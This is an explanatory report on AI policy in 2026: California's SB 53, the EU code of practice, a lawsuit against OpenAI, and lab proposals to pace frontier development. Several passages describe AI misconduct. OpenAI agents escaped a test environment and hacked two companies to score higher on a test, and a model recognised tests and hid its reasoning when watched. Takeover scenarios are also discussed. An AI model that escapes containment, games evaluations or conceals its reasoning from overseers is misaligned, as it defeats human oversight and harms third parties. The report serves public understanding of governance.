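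The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies. The Act also covers Chinese developers who offer their models in Europe, including powerful models they give away.

The American penalties are small. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $1 million every 13 minutes. A 3 percent fine on a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, which might be enough to change a release decision.

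None of the three laws limits how fast labs can develop AI, and they leave a good deal of room to lower safeguards because of a rival. Under SB 53, a lab can put an escape clause in its framework. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the law doesn't bar it from citing a competitor's actions as a reason. But it can't quietly let its filters fall below what its current framework requires.

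The EU can be stricter, because its officials may decide that a lab has not done enough, whatever the lab's own policy requires. But its code gives wide leeway for open models. If Moonshot releases an open model stronger than a signatory's own, the code no longer requires the signatory to protect its model against theft.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a compliance framework separate from their better-known safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. It is in some ways broader than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since it covers the manipulation of public opinion and counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, where the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels,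 and the section on accepting risk has no exception for a rival's behaviour, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

Having two documents also lets a lab keep its more ambitious promises out of the law's reach. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers cases where its practices go beyond legal requirements. It could presumably use the escape clause in that document and still comply with its compliance framework. The compliance framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that they evade oversight.

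On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta used laws older than SB 53 to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, a failure inside the lab, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. SB 53 would fit the case awkwardly because its loss-of-control category requires a death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

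In the suit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agrees, a lab that advertises a safety policy and ignores it could be liable even if neither SB 53 nor any other AI law requires the policy. Labs might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

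Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, which could weaken the incentive to race. In the two-lab example with mild danger, a lab that goes fast against a careful rival takes in 20 more from customers and loses 10 in expected harm. If losing in court meant giving up that 20, going fast would not be worthwhile for a lab that thought it had more than a 50 percent chance of losing. If the rival is already fast, going fast too brings in 40 more, and the chance of losing would have to be above 75 percent.

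## Did the 2026 calls to slow down change what labs did?

Competing labs can't safely agree among themselves to slow down, so several spent 2026 asking governments to make it possible. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed some of their own work, though OpenAI first did so because of an accident. All the leading labs kept releasing new models throughout.

### A call, an accident and a letter

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. No frontier lab had explicitly asked for a pause mechanism before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma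 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Anthropic promised to research how a credible slowdown could work, but did not promise to slow down. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected that knowing what to build is easier than getting rival countries to commit to it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article by a software developer, argues that the June offer would never have to be kept because it applied only if every rival did the same.

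On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Staff also shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

The halt was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI made it without waiting for rivals. But OpenAI was responding to the break-in, and Altman did not connect the halt with Anthropic's call in June. OpenAI stopped some training again in August over the hacking ability of its Astra model. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a pause of a few weeks in its biggest training run. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests, but Astra recognised about half of them as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning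 when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 28 July, between these two halts, 1,224 employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

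OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down, so signing committed no lab to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. But each lab could see from the signatures that senior people at its rivals had the same worry, which makes restraint less risky if the race is a stag hunt.

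Meanwhile, the Trump administration was slowing some releases for its own reasons, as it had with GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls.

### Three steps, and who took them

By early September, labs had made some temporary changes to their pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

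Pachocki then published an essay on 6 September, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until labs had shared standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reads him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to, but can't solve the problem alone.

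Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

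Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Hassabis as the most cautious of the three. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he told the labs to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel.

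| Lab | What its leaders said | What the lab bound itself to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a pause mechanism in June and for pacing in September | Admit evaluators, then take further steps in November |
| OpenAI | Altman and Pachocki backed pacing and, later, common limits | Admit evaluators, and hold back scaling "as needed", with no stated trigger |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis backed Amodei's essay, with caution | Nothing reported beyond the White House Accord |
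| xAI | Musk backed the essay | Nothing reported beyond the Accord |
| Meta | Its chief scientist signed the July letter, but Zuckerberg opposed joint limits | Nothing reported beyond the Accord |

The September essay did not interrupt Anthropic's business. Ten days later the company released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's researchers, told CNBC that Anthropic had "called for pacing, not pausing". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Whether he would delay it is a fair test of his priorities, though a listing affects the pace of research only through the money it brings in.

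### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

A limit on speed needs a measure, and on 22 November Pachocki suggested perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, which here is about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

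According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), OpenAI's own published figures put GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91. Pachocki wrote that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity had appeared below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to train past it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

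Altman backed the idea and said it could help labs set the standards they had agreed to develop under the Accord. But Pachocki did not specify a limit or a date, and the other labs had not publicly replied when Infobae reported the proposal. OpenAI did give up some competitive advantage by publishing its figures, because they show rivals more clearly where it stands.

Before labs could adopt a common limit on training, they would have to make their perplexity scores comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total prediction error of 80 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 0.80 and 0.64 per token. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second lab and let the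 first continue, although their models are equally good.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral party could fix this by testing every lab on the same data. (The three work for the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used.) They see other problems that are harder to fix:

- A lab could deliberately worsen its score. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but might miss subtler ones.
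- Perplexity describes pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Labs could keep improving a model in later stages, perhaps until it matched the best human AI researchers.
- Labs would go on discovering better training methods while the limit held. If one of them then broke the agreement, or the limit ended, it could use all those methods at once and catch up quickly.

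They still favour the proposal, because labs could add to a basic standard later.

### What Anthropic did alone

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced steps that did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues.

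Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters are better at catching misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. If these transfers last, they may slow the company more than the delay in pre-training its next model does, since Anthropic can make up for a late start but not for the absence of those researchers.

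Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. However, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. Misleading investors carries legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to check the dates.

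The early disclosure weakens the case that the delay was a response to the public debate, because Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step toward pacing. Critics on social media suggested that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule. The prospectus doesn't rule out mixed motives, since a lab that needs better security anyway loses less by waiting for it.

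Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

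Anthropic may have given up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei has said this probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic could eventually give up as much through its new hold on general releases, because the hold has no end date and the company earns most of its revenue from recent models.

### Six weeks of delay, two or three days gained

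The day after Amodei's essay, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, from a wide range of results. To estimate a measure's effect, the group models how fast AI progresses as it takes over more of the research, and compares when AI would reach certain levels of ability with and without the measure.

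The estimate is so small because the group assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. During the six weeks, staff can still test new methods, improve existing models and use those models to help with the work. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they learned. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the estimate implies that a lab without its next big model progresses at about 94 percent of its normal speed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

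The group has estimated the effect of several other measures too.

| Measure | Main assumption | AI matches top human AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days later | 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |
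| At most 15% of computing power for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year later | About a year later |

Lifland gives one figure for the pretraining delay, covering dangerous capabilities in general. The last row comes from Larsen and Dean (2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* also gives one figure, for the start of runaway progress. In its example, a lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 64 percent to 19 percent and uses most of the rest to serve customers.

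A wait slows progress more than a delayed run does because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. A 14-day wait delays every generation of models, so the lost time adds up, which is presumably why the effect is larger for the more distant milestone. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and the estimate assumes it lasts.

All these figures measure time, but Amodei justified the six weeks mainly by what Anthropic would do in that time. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones nothing. The estimates are more relevant to the 14-day wait, which is meant to slow the loop and give people time to study a new model. A delay at one lab postpones the first dangerous model only if that lab would have built it.

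### What rivals did in the same weeks

No rival appears to have matched the training delay or the 14-day wait by early December. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus in late October, yet GPT-6.2 Astra, two Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 all came out between 9 and 18 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models in total between mid-October and 18 November.

Labs decide on releases like these months in advance, so the releases can't show how rivals responded to a delay they had only just heard about. A rival postponing its own next training run would be better evidence, but outsiders would learn of it only if the company announced it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader benefits from restraint if the follower is likely enough to hold back too, and Anthropic has little evidence about whether OpenAI or Google would.

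Google's public position is the least clear of the three. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google has announced no limit on using new models to build the next ones. OpenAI slowed down in the summer and has since asked for common limits instead of promising further steps of its own.

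### A law for every American lab

Amodei used the November essay mainly to outline a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- A lab assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a company it licenses, tests the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
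- Every lab admits embedded evaluators.
- A lab waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
- The government can block a model that reaches a set level of ability without safety and security to match.

States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a lab that followed the law could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

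The waiting period, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would make Anthropic's 14-day experiment mandatory for all its American rivals. It might hurt the leading lab most, depending on how Congress defined a "much more capable" model. Suppose one lab finishes a model on 1 March and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 June. With a 75-day wait, the leader can't use its model for research until 15 May. If the rival's model no longer counts as much more capable, the rival can use it at once, and the leader's three-month lead shrinks to 17 days. If the rival also has to wait, the lead stays at three months.

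Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar argument about rules that only labs with large legal teams can follow. Anthropic would find this law easier to follow than its rivals would, because it already has evaluators and a waiting period. But any lab that adopts a practice and then asks for a law requiring it would have this advantage, whether or not it is sincere. Start-ups far behind the frontier would fall outside the law, so the charge is strongest in the case of developers of strong open-weight models, who would have to meet standards written with closed models in mind.

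Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says little about the officials who would have the power to stop its development. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates the problem, since a government that labelled the company a security risk for refusing a contract could use a power over training runs in the same way. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputed judgments whatever the process, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature to settle them.

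Others think the plan does far too little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, and that labs should not trust their own plans to use AI to speed up safety work. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

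Amodei's proposal has a better chance than it would have had a year ago. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Several Republican senators also want action, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid being blocked. If President Trump vetoed the bill, though, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. Wiblin expects a bill with that much support to be fairly weak, and sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring labs to secure their model weights before they train stronger models.

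### The rival outside any agreement

Trump rejected the September essay, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing rejected it too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep control of the technology in Washington. This suspicion is understandable because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American limits on the chips it can buy.

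The US and Chinese governments have agreed on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took to set it up in September, during a Chinese state visit. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country trains. China's top diplomat has also said Beijing is speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

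How much the United States could slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch measures the gap by public release dates, but American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the article adds about two months to the lead.

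Chinese labs have progressed partly by following closely behind American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It attributes about six and a half months of the difference to training on American models' outputs without permission.

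If so, a slowdown would reduce the United States' lead less than it seems. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, each of the four doublings in a sixteenfold advantage adds a little over three months. If American labs halved the computing power they use to develop new capabilities, their 13-month advantage would shrink to just under ten months, and Chinese labs would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Holding back public releases might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese labs would be learning from older models. Anthropic's hold on general releases works this way, but its pretraining delay would do so only later, if it delays the next model's release.

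These averages may overstate the American lead in the abilities that matter most. The ChinaTalk article finds that China is closest to the United States in writing code, which makes up most of AI research. American labs now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder, but customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. Some tests also show a very small overall gap. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one of them, the Respan Index.

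A lead of seven to nine months leaves room for the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes. It leaves much less for the year that Larsen and Dean's limit on computing power would gain, unless China slowed down too, and none for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that starting with American rules may be best. For a longer slowdown, the United States would need an agreement with China, which has so far agreed only to a hotline.
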